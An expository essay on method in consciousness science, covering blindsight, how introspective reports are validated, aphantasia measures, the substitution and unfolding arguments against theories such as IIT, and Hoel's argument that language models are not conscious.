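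With stationary targets, however, GY seemed more sensitive when he had to choose than when he answered yes or no, even after the researchers corrected for the difference between the tasks. That suggests he could use some information for guessing that he couldn't use for detecting. Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed that his criterion might have varied from trial to trial, which adds noise to yes-or-no answers but not to forced choices. For example, if the volunteer's criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, her measured sensitivity on yes-or-no trials would fall from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.7, even though her visual system was picking up the same amount of information.

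Phillips welcomes this explanation, but Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, ask why GY's criterion would vary for stationary targets but not for moving ones. They suggest that GY had no experience of the stationary targets to help him keep his criterion steady. Phillips could reply that GY has had more practice with what motion looks like on his blind side. Michel and Lau consider this reply plausible but speculative.

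They put more weight on an experiment in which GY performed equally well on both sides because the stimuli on his good side were weaker. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, so he wasn't just being more timid there. But his high bets on that side matched his correct answers less closely. He seemed to know that he did well overall without being able to tell which trials he got right.

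Phillips points out that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver may obey traffic lights as well as anyone else by noticing which lamp is lit, without seeing the colours others see. GY might have had experiences on his blind side that were good enough to guess from but too strange for him to count as seeing. This would explain the 43% and the 3%. It does less to explain why, within the blind side, altering a stimulus's contrast or speed also changes reported awareness in ways that performance doesn't match.

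Michel and Lau also question whether a criterion affects only what people say. They suggest that, besides a response criterion for reporting an experience, the brain has a perceptual criterion, a level that a signal must reach before the person experiences anything. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire at random, yet people don't keep hallucinating faint elephants. Damage to the visual cortex might leave a patient with useful signals that never reach the perceptual criterion. This patient could press the same buttons on every trial as one who sees weakly but reports cautiously, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

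Asking patients about their experience in a different way gives Phillips some support. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth let GY report being "aware" of a stimulus rather than having "seen" it, he responded across nearly all of his supposedly blind field. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025), all eight patients with cerebral blindness reported some vision or non-visual sensation in their blind field, though four did so on fewer than 10% of trials.

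These reports show that "blind" often overstates what the patients lack. Michel and Lau accept that patients are sometimes aware of *something*, but an experience could explain how DB told an X from an O only if it carried information about shape, and a vague sense that something had happened wouldn't. Some patients seem to have only that vague sense. The review *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes a study of 17 people with damage to the visual cortex, four of whom could sense that a stimulus was present but identified it no better than chance. So awareness can also occur without accurate performance, which makes it hard to treat either as a reliable measure of the other.

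### Irvine's case against validating reports

Irvine argues that disputes like this one show why introspective reports can't settle the big questions about consciousness. Before researchers rely on a report in a difficult case, they need some reason to think it is accurate. They could compare it with an objective measure of what a person can detect or discriminate, whatever she says about the experience. But the two conflict in precisely the cases that researchers care about. Judging GY's denials by how well he guesses assumes that good guessing indicates consciousness, which is what the dispute is about.

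Irvine adds that researchers tend to trust reports that agree with other evidence and ignore those that don't. In that case, she argues, the reports add no evidence of their own, because they are either redundant or rejected.

The other way to validate reports is to learn how introspection produces them. Irvine doubts this will succeed either, because so many things affect a report, including memory, expectations and the details of the task. Schwitzgebel has called the process "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". Researchers would also need to know what the undistorted experience was like before they could find out how some factor distorts reports. Irvine thinks they could validate introspection only after answering the questions they wanted to use it for.

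Her claim that agreement makes reports redundant is too strong. Suppose an objective measure is right 80% of the time about whether someone is conscious of a letter and her report is right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 90%.

The weaker measure has raised the researcher's confidence from 80% to 90%. Irvine could answer that nobody knows these percentages or whether the errors are independent. That is a serious problem for the calculation, but it doesn't imply that reports add nothing.

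### How two imperfect measures can correct each other

Michel thinks that scepticism like Irvine's rests on the fallacy that a measure can be calibrated only against one that is already accurate. If that were true, scientists could never have made a good thermometer. Early investigators had to rely on their sense of hot and cold, which they knew was unreliable. They checked their first thermoscopes, which showed whether one thing was hotter than another, against what they felt in ordinary cases.

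They then found cases in which the thermoscope did better than touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. It can't be both, so her sense of temperature is wrong. The thermoscope doesn't give conflicting readings for the same water. It was therefore as good as touch when touch was reliable, and better in cases like this one.

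Michel thinks researchers can do something similar with consciousness, starting from two rough principles: the better someone sees a thing, the more likely she is to be conscious of it, and people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. If a large picture of a squirrel appears for three seconds and a volunteer has to press a button, her sensitivity is a good guide to whether she consciously saw it. If a way of collecting reports gives results that agree with sensitivity in such easy cases, researchers have some reason to trust it.

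The two principles conflict in blindsight, where Michel says the second gives researchers a reason to doubt that sensitivity indicates consciousness. A method based on reports is better overall if it does as well as sensitivity in ordinary cases and better in cases like blindsight. Michel claims only that nothing about consciousness rules this work out, not that anyone has completed it.

Michel also answers the worry about crazy spaghetti. Researchers need to model only the errors that persist, not everything that affects introspection, because random errors average out over repeated trials. In a 2010 experiment, Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan briefly showed people a string of letters, asked whether it was a word, and had them bet either £5 or 50 pence on their answer. Betting gives people a reason to be careful, but someone who hates losing money may bet low even when she is fairly sure.

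Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal gambler would bet at each level of performance, and how someone who minded losses more than gains would bet. Their participants' bets closely followed the second pattern, and Fleming and Dolan could estimate how averse each person was to losing. Other researchers then designed versions of the task in which people couldn't lose money.

This successfully corrects the measure and shows that introspective judgements can be modelled at least in part. But the ideal gambler bets according to her chance of being right about the word rather than how it looked to her. GY bet as readily on his blind side as on his good side, though he reported almost no awareness on the blind side. Removing people's fear of losing money would make their bets a better guide to their confidence, but researchers would still have to argue that confidence is a guide to experience.

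### Why the thermometer analogy isn't enough

Mckilliam agrees with Michel's conclusion but thinks Michel hasn't answered the sceptics' two best arguments. One of them, which Mckilliam calls the primacy worry, is that people know only through introspection, from their own case, that seeing well usually goes with being conscious. If every other measure gets its authority from introspection, it is hard to see how any such measure could overrule introspection.

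The lukewarm water example doesn't help with this, because the same water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other, which shows that something is wrong even without a thermoscope. The blindsight patient GY consistently says that he doesn't see the stimulus, so his reports don't conflict in this way. Researchers can also assume that a bucket of water has roughly one temperature, but they can't assume that two people, or one person on two occasions, have the same experience.

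His other concern is arbitrariness. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and there is nothing else to go on, the sensible response is to believe neither. Michel trusts GY's reports over GY's performance, and Phillips does the opposite. If reports and performance are equally good evidence, both choices are arbitrary, and researchers may choose whichever measure suits the theory they already hold.

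Some conflicts between introspective reports and other measures are easy to settle. People with Anton syndrome have lost most of their sight through damage to the visual cortex, but they insist that they can see, and they describe scenes that aren't there. No one thinks researchers should stay neutral about whether to trust these reports. However, researchers lack a principled way to reach that kind of verdict in cases where they disagree.

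### Mckilliam's method

Mckilliam proposes what he calls natural kind reasoning, which repeatedly asks what would best explain all the evidence. Applied to consciousness, it has three steps:

1. Start with people's introspective reports and treat them as a guide that may be wrong.
2. Look for abilities and brain processes that vary with the reports so regularly that a common underlying mechanism is the best explanation.
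3. When a report conflicts with other evidence, use signs of that mechanism to decide which to believe.

He illustrates this with two buckets of water. One feels cold to a person and the other considerably warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Her two sensations are consistent with each other, since the buckets might really differ in temperature. But thermometer readings have agreed with touch so often that both almost certainly respond to the same thing. If nobody can find anything wrong with the thermometer this time, the best explanation is that her sense of touch was inaccurate.

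This is a good answer to the primacy worry. People first came to trust thermometers because the readings matched what they felt, but they can still reasonably believe the thermometer over their hand. A measure can therefore correct the same judgments that first gave people reason to trust it. The answer to the arbitrariness worry works only if one explanation of the evidence is better than the others. That depends on the details of each case, and Mckilliam uses mental imagery to show how it might be settled.

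### The case of mental imagery

When some people imagine their house, they have something like a faint visual experience of it, while others say they have none. Francis Galton noticed this difference when he collected descriptions of mental images in 1880. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* (2025) recounts his surprise at finding that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation". For more than a century, nobody could tell whether people who reported little or no imagery really lacked images or only described them more modestly than others did.

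Researchers now usually measure imagery with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, or VVIQ, which David Marks published in 1973. People imagine a series of scenes and rate each image from 1 ("no image at all") to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). The 16 ratings add up to a score between 16 and 80. People who report having no imagery, a condition that Adam Zeman and colleagues named aphantasia in 2015, typically score below 20. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) puts them at about 4% of the population.

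The questionnaire can't show whether people's answers are accurate, since two people with the same faint image could rate it differently, one giving it a 1 and the other a 3. The most useful evidence comes from three effects that don't depend on how people use the scale.

One test uses binocular rivalry. When one eye is shown a red grid and the other a green one, people who have just imagined a green grid are more likely to see green first. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson reported in 2018 that people with aphantasia showed almost none of this priming. The test still relies on reports, and a participant with ordinary imagery might lean towards reporting the colour she had just imagined, but she is reporting which grid she saw, not how vivid an image was.

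Wicken, Keogh and Pearson measured skin conductance, which rises with fear, while people read frightening stories. The response was considerably weaker in people with aphantasia. The two groups' responses to frightening pictures didn't differ significantly, which shows that the weaker response to the stories wasn't just because people with aphantasia are calmer or sweat less than others.

Pupil measurements give similar results. Pupils respond to the brightness of an imagined object much as they do to that of a real one, but Lachlan Kay and colleagues found no significant response when people with aphantasia tried to imagine objects. These participants' pupils reacted normally to real light and to mental effort, so a general problem with their pupils doesn't explain the result. The pattern would also be hard to produce on purpose.

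People with aphantasia differ from other people in their pupil responses, skin responses and binocular rivalry, which there would be no reason to expect if they had ordinary images and merely described them modestly. Mckilliam suggests that one kind of brain processing produces the experience of imagery, primes rivalry, amplifies emotion and changes pupil size. If so, researchers can use the last three effects to check an individual's report.

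### Catching someone who is wrong about her imagery

Suppose a woman says that she has vivid images, but imagining a green grid doesn't affect what she sees, frightening stories leave her skin unchanged, and her pupils don't respond when she imagines the sun. The tests may have failed, or the three effects may not be reliable signs of imagery. But if the experimenters can't find a fault in the tests, and the effects accompany imagery in nearly everyone else, Mckilliam thinks the evidence begins to favour a third explanation, that she is mistaken about her own experience.

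How strongly it favours that explanation depends on how good the tests are. Some invented figures show how the reasoning works. Suppose 95% of people who report vivid images really have them, so the odds are 19 to 1 in her favour. Suppose also that each test misses 30% of people who have imagery and correctly comes out negative for 90% of people who don't. If the tests fail independently, three negative results are

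0.9³ ÷ 0.3³ = 27

times as likely if she has no imagery. The odds are then 19 to 27, which makes it about 59% likely that she is wrong. But if the three tests tend to fail in the same people, for instance because those people found the imagining tasks boring, the results might be worth little more than a single test. The ratio would then be only 3, and she would still be about 86% likely to be right.

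So a report can be outweighed, but only by several independent tests, and researchers would have to measure the failure rates that these figures assume. Measuring them is partly circular. To find out how often a test misses people with imagery, researchers have to decide who has it, and at first they can go only by what people say. Mckilliam's method allows for this, because it starts from reports in general and corrects particular ones later. The circularity would be a serious problem for the method only if most people were wrong about their imagery to begin with.

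### Unconscious images

The opposite case, in which someone says she has no mental images but shows all three effects, is harder to interpret. She may have conscious images and be wrong to deny it, or she may be right and her brain may produce images unconsciously.

An experiment by Eugene Kwok and colleagues makes the second possibility worth taking seriously. They gave people phrases such as "red apple" and asked them either to imagine the object or to try *not* to imagine it. In both cases, the phrase affected which colour people saw first in binocular rivalry. The philosopher Bence Nanay concludes that unconscious imagery causes the priming. But people who try not to picture an apple often picture it briefly anyway, so conscious images may have caused some of the priming.

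If Nanay is right, rivalry priming is a sign of imagery but not specifically of conscious imagery, so the test can't show that someone who denies having images is wrong. Mckilliam replies that Nanay's hypothesis predicts a third group of people, who have only unconscious imagery and who differ in their brains and abilities both from people with aphantasia and from people with conscious images. If a thorough search finds no such group, the best explanation is that the person who denies having images is mistaken. If researchers do find one, they can check whether that person belongs to it.

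This would be progress, but might not end the argument. If the group's visual areas produced images that never reached the systems for memory and speech, Lamme and defenders of GNWT could still disagree about whether those images were conscious, as they do about letters that people can't report.

Some results also fit poorly with the idea of a single mechanism. Researchers have often attributed the response times in Shepard's mental rotation task to mental images, but in 2022, Zoë Pounder and colleagues found the same pattern in people with low imagery scores. Their group included anyone scoring below 32, so some may have had faint images. People with aphantasia often say they solve such problems without picturing anything, and Keogh and colleagues found some support for this. The best explanation may be that the task never required a conscious image, which would make it a poor sign of imagery.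 But researchers have to be careful with this explanation, because they could protect any proposed mechanism by rejecting each test that conflicted with it.

### What newer imagery studies add

*The heart's eye* (2025) found further differences between people with extremely vivid imagery and people with aphantasia when they imagined a loved one or an intimate scene. In people with vivid imagery, the heart sped up and the visual areas at the back of the brain became active. In people with aphantasia, heart rate barely changed, those areas showed little or no activity, and the brain's electrical responses were smaller and shorter. Because the study compared the two extremes, it provides less evidence about whether a score of 45 means something different from a score of 55.

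Other differences are less visual. According to *Missing images* (2025), people with aphantasia recall fewer details of their own past, including times, places and emotions as well as what things looked like. In an experiment described in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, reading sentences about hand actions, such as pulling out a hair, didn't produce the usual motor system response in people with aphantasia.

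These findings make it even less likely that people with aphantasia are merely describing ordinary imagery in modest terms. But they also make the common mechanism harder to identify. If people with aphantasia differ in memory and movement as well as imagery, a weak response to a frightening story might come from one of those other differences. Silvanto (2025), in *Interoception, insula, and agency*, proposes that aphantasia arises because the insula processes signals from the body less precisely, which weakens the brain's predictions about what it is imagining. If so, the underlying cause of aphantasia, rather than the lack of images, may weaken some bodily responses. The normal response to frightening pictures counts against a general bodily deficit, but it doesn't rule out one that affects only responses to imagined events. *Missing images* describes the neural basis of aphantasia as still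 under debate.

### From imagery to the disputed cases

Imagery was a favourable case for Mckilliam's method. Researchers wanted to know whether people differ as they say they do, and they could look for bodily differences between those who report images and those who don't. They could also accept most people's reports while they checked a few. But in blindsight, researchers disagree about how much a report should count as evidence.

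In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, Mckilliam (2025) is more cautious about this than in his work on imagery. Investigators of temperature had a single thing to converge on. Research on consciousness seems to involve several real, overlapping things, such as making information widely available, monitoring one's own mind and processing sensory detail. Researchers who begin with slightly different assumptions might each refine their measures carefully and end up measuring different things.

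He compares this to Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. One starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with

*x* − *f*(*x*) ÷ *f′*(*x*),

where *f′*(*x*) is the slope of the curve at that point. For the curve *x*² − 4, a first guess of 1 leads to 2.5, then 2.05, and on towards 2. A first guess of −1 leads to −2.5, then −2.05, and on towards −2. Both calculations are correct, and more steps only take them closer to different answers.

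Someone who begins by trusting reports might identify consciousness with information that is widely available in the brain, and would conclude that GY doesn't consciously see the stimulus. Someone who begins by trusting performance might identify it with sensory processing and conclude that he does. Mckilliam has suggested that researchers may agree more than they seem to about starting from introspection, but he calls this speculative. Phillips, for one, thinks GY's denials are misleading.

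The second step of the method also requires researchers to know that an ability goes with consciousness rather than with something that usually accompanies it. For example, people who consciously see a stimulus are better at overriding the response it would otherwise trigger, and quicker to notice when a pattern they have learned no longer holds. Mckilliam suggests looking for such abilities in fish, which can't report anything. But stimuli that people consciously see also tend to produce stronger signals in the brain, and these abilities might require only a strong signal. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel disputes a claim by Michel and Lau about signal strength, though he finds Michel's wider challenge to such inferences convincing.

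It is also hard to check whether people feel their feet in their shoes when they aren't attending to them. Researchers could ask people to attend to their feet, find the brain activity that goes with feeling them, and then look for it when people's minds are elsewhere. If the activity disappeared, the feeling might have stopped, or the activity might have reflected only attention. To tell which, researchers would need people who felt their feet without attending to them, but they were trying to find out whether such people exist. The overflow dispute raises much the same problem, because researchers have no full report to start from for the letters that people can't name.

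## Which theories can be refuted by data

To test a theory of consciousness, researchers need two separate judgements about what someone is experiencing. Suppose the volunteer from earlier sections looks at a screen while a scanner records her brain. A supporter of GNWT finds ignition in the recording and predicts that she experiences a K. An experimenter who hasn't seen the recording hears her say "I saw a K" and infers that she experienced one. If she had said "I saw nothing", the inference would have conflicted with the prediction, which would have counted against the theory.

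A result that contradicts a theory of consciousness counts against it only as far as we trust the inference from what a volunteer reports to what she experienced, since a cautious volunteer might deny seeing a letter that she saw. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that these tests have a worse problem, because most current theories are either refuted before anyone runs an experiment or impossible to refute.

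### What a test consists of

Kleiner and Hoel break a test down into three operations:

- *Observation* (*obs*) takes a physical system, such as a brain, and produces a set of data about it, *o*.
- *Prediction* (*pred*) applies a theory to the data and gives the experiences that the theory allows.
- *Inference* (*inf*) is the experimenter's judgement, from the same data, of what the experience was.

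Prediction and inference normally use different parts of the data. The theorist works from what happens inside the system, such as a brain scan, and the experimenter works from what comes out, such as a spoken answer. The data falsify the theory when

*inf*(*o*) ∉ *pred*(*o*),

which means that the inferred experience isn't one of those the theory allows.

Some experimenters avoid asking people what they experience. They might first establish that certain eye movements go with seeing one of the images in binocular rivalry, and then track those movements instead. Kleiner and Hoel count this as inference too, because the experimenter still needs some sign of the experience besides the theory's own prediction.

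A strange prediction can't refute a theory by itself. IIT implies that a fairly simple grid of connected elements can have a high Φ, and critics have held this against the theory. But nobody has an independent way to find out what the grid experiences, so the prediction conflicts only with people's intuitions about grids.

### Swapping one system for another

Now suppose that two systems give exactly the same reports but work differently inside, and that a theory predicts incompatible experiences for them. Kleiner and Hoel call the swap from one to the other a *substitution*. If *p* is the original system and *S*(*p*) is its replacement, then

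*pred*(*obs*(*p*)) ∩ *pred*(*obs*(*S*(*p*))) = ∅,

which means that no experience fits both predictions. The experimenter gets the same reports from both systems and so infers the same experience. That experience can fit one prediction at most, so either the theory is wrong about one of the systems or the inference is.

Kleiner and Hoel prove that, for every possible report, two systems could give that report even though the theory predicts different experiences for them. The proof assumes that the theory doesn't make the same prediction about every system and that a system's insides can vary independently of its reports. They conclude that either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory is already refuted, even if it fits every brain that anyone has tested.

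A very small device shows how two systems can match. Suppose a unit has to remember whether a K has appeared. At each moment *t*, the input *x*ₜ is 1 if there is a K on the screen and 0 if there isn't. The unit is on if there is a K now or if the unit was on a moment ago:

*m*ₜ = *x*ₜ OR *m*ₜ₋₁.

The unit's output loops back into it, which makes the device *recurrent*. For a run of three moments, an engineer could get the same answer without a loop by giving each moment its own unit and passing the result along the row:

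*m*₃ = (*x*₁ OR *x*₂) OR *x*₃.

Of the eight possible runs, both devices output "no" for the one without a K and "yes" for the other seven, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs. But the second device is *feedforward*, meaning signals only move forward through it. The engineer has *unfolded* the loop into a row of copies, and would need about a thousand copies for a run of a thousand moments.

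In principle, engineers could do the same with much larger networks. Mathematicians have proved that recurrent and feedforward networks can each approximate any input-output function as closely as anyone likes. IIT treats the two very differently, though, because a feedforward network always has a Φ of zero. If one network of each kind did the volunteer's task, the results would look like this:

| Network | What it reports | What the experimenter infers | What IIT predicts |
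| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent | "I saw a K" | It experienced a K | Some experience |
| Feedforward | "I saw a K" | It experienced a K | No experience |

### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, had already used such pairs against IIT and Lamme's recurrent processing theory. They call these causal structure theories, because both make consciousness depend on how the parts of a system affect each other. The argument runs:

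1. Scientists rely on physical measurements, which in this field means people's reports or measures known to track them.
2. Every recurrent system has feedforward counterparts with the same input-output function.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can distinguish them except by examining their insides.
4. Researchers can't decide in advance that some brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which activity does.
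5. So causal structure theories are false if the feedforward counterparts can be conscious, and outside science if their supporters insist that the counterparts can't be.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same signals as the original tissue, so the patient still says that she enjoys the sound of rain. A supporter of IIT would have to say that her experience of sound had changed, though no hearing test could reveal it. Nobody knows how to build such an implant, but the argument requires only that one is possible.

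Designers could also change what a system experiences, according to IIT, without changing what it reports. They could insert a recurrent device that transforms a signal by some function *g*, followed by a feedforward part that undoes the transformation:

*g*⁻¹(*g*(*x*)) = *x*.

The inserted device can have as high a Φ as its designers like without changing the final output. According to IIT, the part with the highest Φ determines the system's experience, so a network might report seeing a cat when, on the theory's account, it was smelling ham.

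Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may be a good marker of consciousness in people. Recurrent networks usually need far fewer neurons than feedforward ones, so they fit more easily inside a skull, and brains benefit from integrating information. For these reasons, awake brains would probably have a high Φ even if Φ weren't consciousness. This point is more modest and more convincing than the claim that IIT is false or unscientific. If Φ is high in awake people and low in people in dreamless sleep, IIT can explain that, but so can a theory on which consciousness depends on what the brain does with the information.

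### Theories that no report could contradict

A theorist might try to avoid substitutions by tying predictions to reports. Behaviourism is the simplest case, since it holds that being conscious is just behaving in certain ways. If a behaviourist and an experimenter both go by the volunteer's answer, they will agree whatever she says. Kleiner and Hoel call this *strict dependence*. It holds when

*o*ᵢ = *f*(*o*ᵣ),

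where *o*ᵣ is the report data, *o*ᵢ is the data the theory uses, and *f* is a fixed rule for getting from one to the other. They prove that a theory like this is either already false or impossible to falsify. Researchers would learn nothing from the experiment, because they could work out whether the theory passes from the design alone.

They suggest that this arguably applies to GNWT, if the theory means that consciousness is simply whatever information a person can report. But researchers don't usually test GNWT in that form. They look for ignition in brain recordings, and GNWT could fail that test because someone could show ignition while denying that she saw anything. But once ignition and reports can vary independently, another system might give the same reports without any ignition, and the substitution argument applies again.

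Doerig and colleagues think their argument doesn't apply to GNWT, because a network can broadcast information without loops. In their sketch, each layer copies the contents of the workspace to the next, and other processes can read those contents at any layer. Kleiner and Hoel allow a wider range of replacements, including computer programs that may have nothing like a workspace.

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that substitutions don't exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, which say that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on how it is built. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel disagrees in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2026), arguing that if a functionalist theory's predictions have to change whenever the reports do, the two can never conflict and the theory is untestable.

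Hoel also gives a general way to find a replacement. Any function that a computer can carry out has a shortest program. If a theory makes different predictions about a given program and the shortest one with the same outputs, replacing the first with the second produces a mismatch. If a theory never makes different predictions about two such programs, its predictions depend only on the outputs.

Kleiner and Hoel think a good theory's predictions must have some connection to reports but still be able to conflict with them. They call this *lenient dependency*, and in 2020 they knew of no theory that had it.

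### Whether the swaps are fair

The substitution argument depends on a report being equally good evidence whatever produces it, but other measurements don't work this way. If someone holds a match under a thermometer in a cold room, a reading of 40 degrees doesn't refute a theory of temperature, because the heated thermometer is a bad guide to the room. A supporter of IIT could similarly say that "I saw a K" is good evidence when it comes from a volunteer and poor evidence when it comes from a feedforward network built to give her answers. Inferring an experience from the report would then be correct for the volunteer but not for the network.

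Kleiner and Hoel consider a strict version of this reply, in which only human reports count. They object that researchers would then have to ignore an octopus that behaved as if it were in pain. They also think substitutions may be possible within human brains. For instance, experimenters might use magnetic stimulation to change brain activity without changing the report.

These objections to a strict rule are fair, but a researcher can give a report less weight without ignoring it. She needs a reason that doesn't come from the theory she is testing. Dismissing the feedforward network because its Φ is zero would be circular, as Doerig and colleagues point out. A better reason is that its designers chose its answers to match a person's, so it would give them whether or not it experienced anything. This reason is weaker for the patient with the implant, since most of her brain is unchanged.

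Critics have also attacked the premise that researchers can't use brain activity as evidence. Researchers can't assume at the start that recurrent processing indicates consciousness, but Mckilliam's method might later give them grounds to conclude that it does. In people, however, recurrent processing occurs together with abilities such as integrating information. A feedforward copy of a recurrent system would have the same abilities without the recurrence, and human data wouldn't show whether consciousness depends on the recurrence or the abilities.

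Supporters of IIT instead reply that their theory starts from experience, not behaviour. The blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a defence of this kind. The defenders also think it fair to use what is known about a person's internal structure when comparing her with a black box that gives the same answers.

According to Kleiner and Hoel, starting from experience would remove the need for tests only if experience led to a single theory, but IIT's axioms don't determine its mathematics. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that the reply undermines IIT, because if reports can differ completely from experiences, people can't trust reports about experience, including the ones behind the axioms. A supporter could appeal to direct acquaintance with her own experience,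 but her feedforward copy would state and defend the same axioms in the same words.

Herzog and colleagues also conclude that consciousness, as IIT describes it, has no causal power. That seems too strong. A lamp that can run on a battery is still powered by the mains when it is plugged in. Likewise, recurrent processing could cause the volunteer's report, even though a feedforward network could have produced the same words.

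Brains may also be harder to replace than fixed networks. The row of three units matches the loop for only three moments, and its connections never change, whereas a brain's connections change as a person learns. Hoel cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed feedforward network can't replace a recurrent one that keeps changing its own connections. This protects theories about brains from the swap that Doerig and colleagues describe, but not from a replacement that also learns.

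The substitution argument shows that human experiments can't determine which of two features consciousness depends on if those features always occur together in human brains. It would show that IIT or GNWT is false only if we trusted reports from any system as much as we trust reports from people, and there are reasons not to.

### Four criteria for theories

*Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) makes the unfolding argument one of four criteria for any theory that claims support from data, and applies the four criteria to 13 theories.

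A theory of consciousness should first explain paradigm cases, in which people are sometimes conscious of a thing and sometimes not, as in masking. The rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own, isn't a paradigm case, because they are conscious throughout and only the content of their experience changes. Introspection alone isn't enough to study paradigm cases, since people can't introspect an experience they didn't have.

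Supporters of a theory affected by the unfolding argument should explain how an experiment could still support or falsify the theory. They should also say what it implies about very small networks, since many theories imply that a network of fewer than ten neurons could be conscious. Requiring more neurons doesn't solve this problem, because a million neurons that all do the same thing behave like one. Theorists who accept that small networks are conscious have to explain why a brain containing billions of them seems to have a single consciousness.

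Finally, a theory should specify which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Doerig and colleagues show a scan of a person who lives a normal life with greatly reduced brain volume. A theorist who links consciousness to particular brain structures would need to say which functions of those structures this person's brain also performs.

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory is the only openly illusionist theory that Doerig and colleagues assess. According to Graziano, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of where the limbs are. The model leaves out the physical details, so people describe their attention as something ethereal inside them and call it consciousness. The table gives Doerig and colleagues' verdicts on this theory and three others.

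| Theory | Paradigm cases | Unfolding argument | Small networks | Other systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNWT | Explains them by whether information enters the workspace | Not affected if broadcasting needs no loops | A problem, because a few neurons can form a workspace | Any system with a workspace is conscious |
| IIT | Explains them by whether something contributes to the part with the highest Φ | Affected | Accepts that two connected neurons are conscious, by a partly arbitrary criterion | Gives a precise answer for any system |
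| Higher-order theory | Explains them by whether a higher-order representation occurs | Not affected | A problem if any two-stage program counts | A problem if only human thought counts |
| Attention schema theory | Could explain them by whether the brain models its attention to something | Not affected | Probably not a problem, because the model has to be fairly complex | Unclear, because the theory doesn't define the modelling precisely |

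Doerig and colleagues don't think anyone should discard a theory for failing a criterion, but none of the four theories meets them all. For example, if supporters of higher-order theory define a higher-order representation loosely, a trivial program has one, but if they define it as human thought, the theory implies nothing about an octopus.

The criteria apply to illusionists only when they claim to explain data such as masking. Frankish presents illusionism mainly as a claim about what experience is, which no masking experiment could refute. But a failure to explain why people believe experience has special qualities would count against it. Hoel thinks theories of why people *claim* to be conscious are at high risk of being untestable, because their predictions and the experimenter's inferences both come from those claims. An illusionist could reply that researchers can still test such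 a theory against what people say and when they say it.

The criterion about small networks has less support from data than the others. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that there are no paradigm cases for small networks. Nobody can currently infer whether a handful of neurons experiences anything, so a theory that implies they do hasn't failed a test. A supporter of IIT who accepts that two neurons could be conscious has contradicted only an intuition. The criterion is still useful for finding theories whose supporters haven't said exactly what they mean.

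*Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* reports general agreement that a theory needs an unconscious case to compare with the conscious one. The other criteria caused controversy, especially over whether first-person data contain information that outside observers can't get. Some critics object that the criteria favour functionalists by relying on comparisons between systems that perform the same functions. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, propose seven questions that every theory should answer. They leave out challenges like the unfolding argument because these arise from particular theoretical commitments.

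Comparisons between conscious and unconscious cases can refute some theories in the ordinary way. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, review experiments on how people use information when they are aware of it and when they aren't. They chose studies designed to rule out the simpler explanation that people had less information when they were unaware.

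Awareness was most clearly associated with control over attention, while people could link a simple feature to a location without being aware of it. If that is right, consciousness can't be the same thing as this kind of simple linking. But Lamme could again say that people had experiences they denied, so the results wouldn't count against his theory in the same way.

### An argument about language models

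Hoel uses substitution to argue that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, aren't conscious. In simplified form, the argument is:

1. There is a true theory of consciousness that is testable, meaning that some possible result would count against it.
2. No testable theory could imply that a lookup table is conscious. A lookup table is just a list that pairs each input with an output, so a theorist would have nothing to go on except the outputs, which the experimenter already uses.
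3. For any language model in ordinary use, there is a simple feedforward network that gives almost exactly the same answers, and a lookup table that gives the same answers as that network.
4. If a theory implies that the model is conscious and the table isn't, the swap refutes it, because their answers are the same. If it implies that both are conscious, it isn't testable.
5. So the true theory doesn't imply that the model is conscious, and the model isn't conscious.

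Nobody could build the table for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table covering every ten-word prompt would need 50,000¹⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁷. But Hoel only needs the table to be possible in principle, as with the implant.

Hoel thinks the argument may not apply to people because they never stop learning. A lookup table always gives the same answer to the same input, but a person may answer a repeated question differently because hearing it the first time changed her. A language model receives the whole conversation again as part of each new input, so it seems to remember, but its internal connections stay fixed. A theory that linked consciousness to continual learning could also be testable, because people can learn things that don't show in their behaviour straight away. Hoel presents continual learning as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and says the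 argument doesn't rule out consciousness in the same way while a model is being trained.

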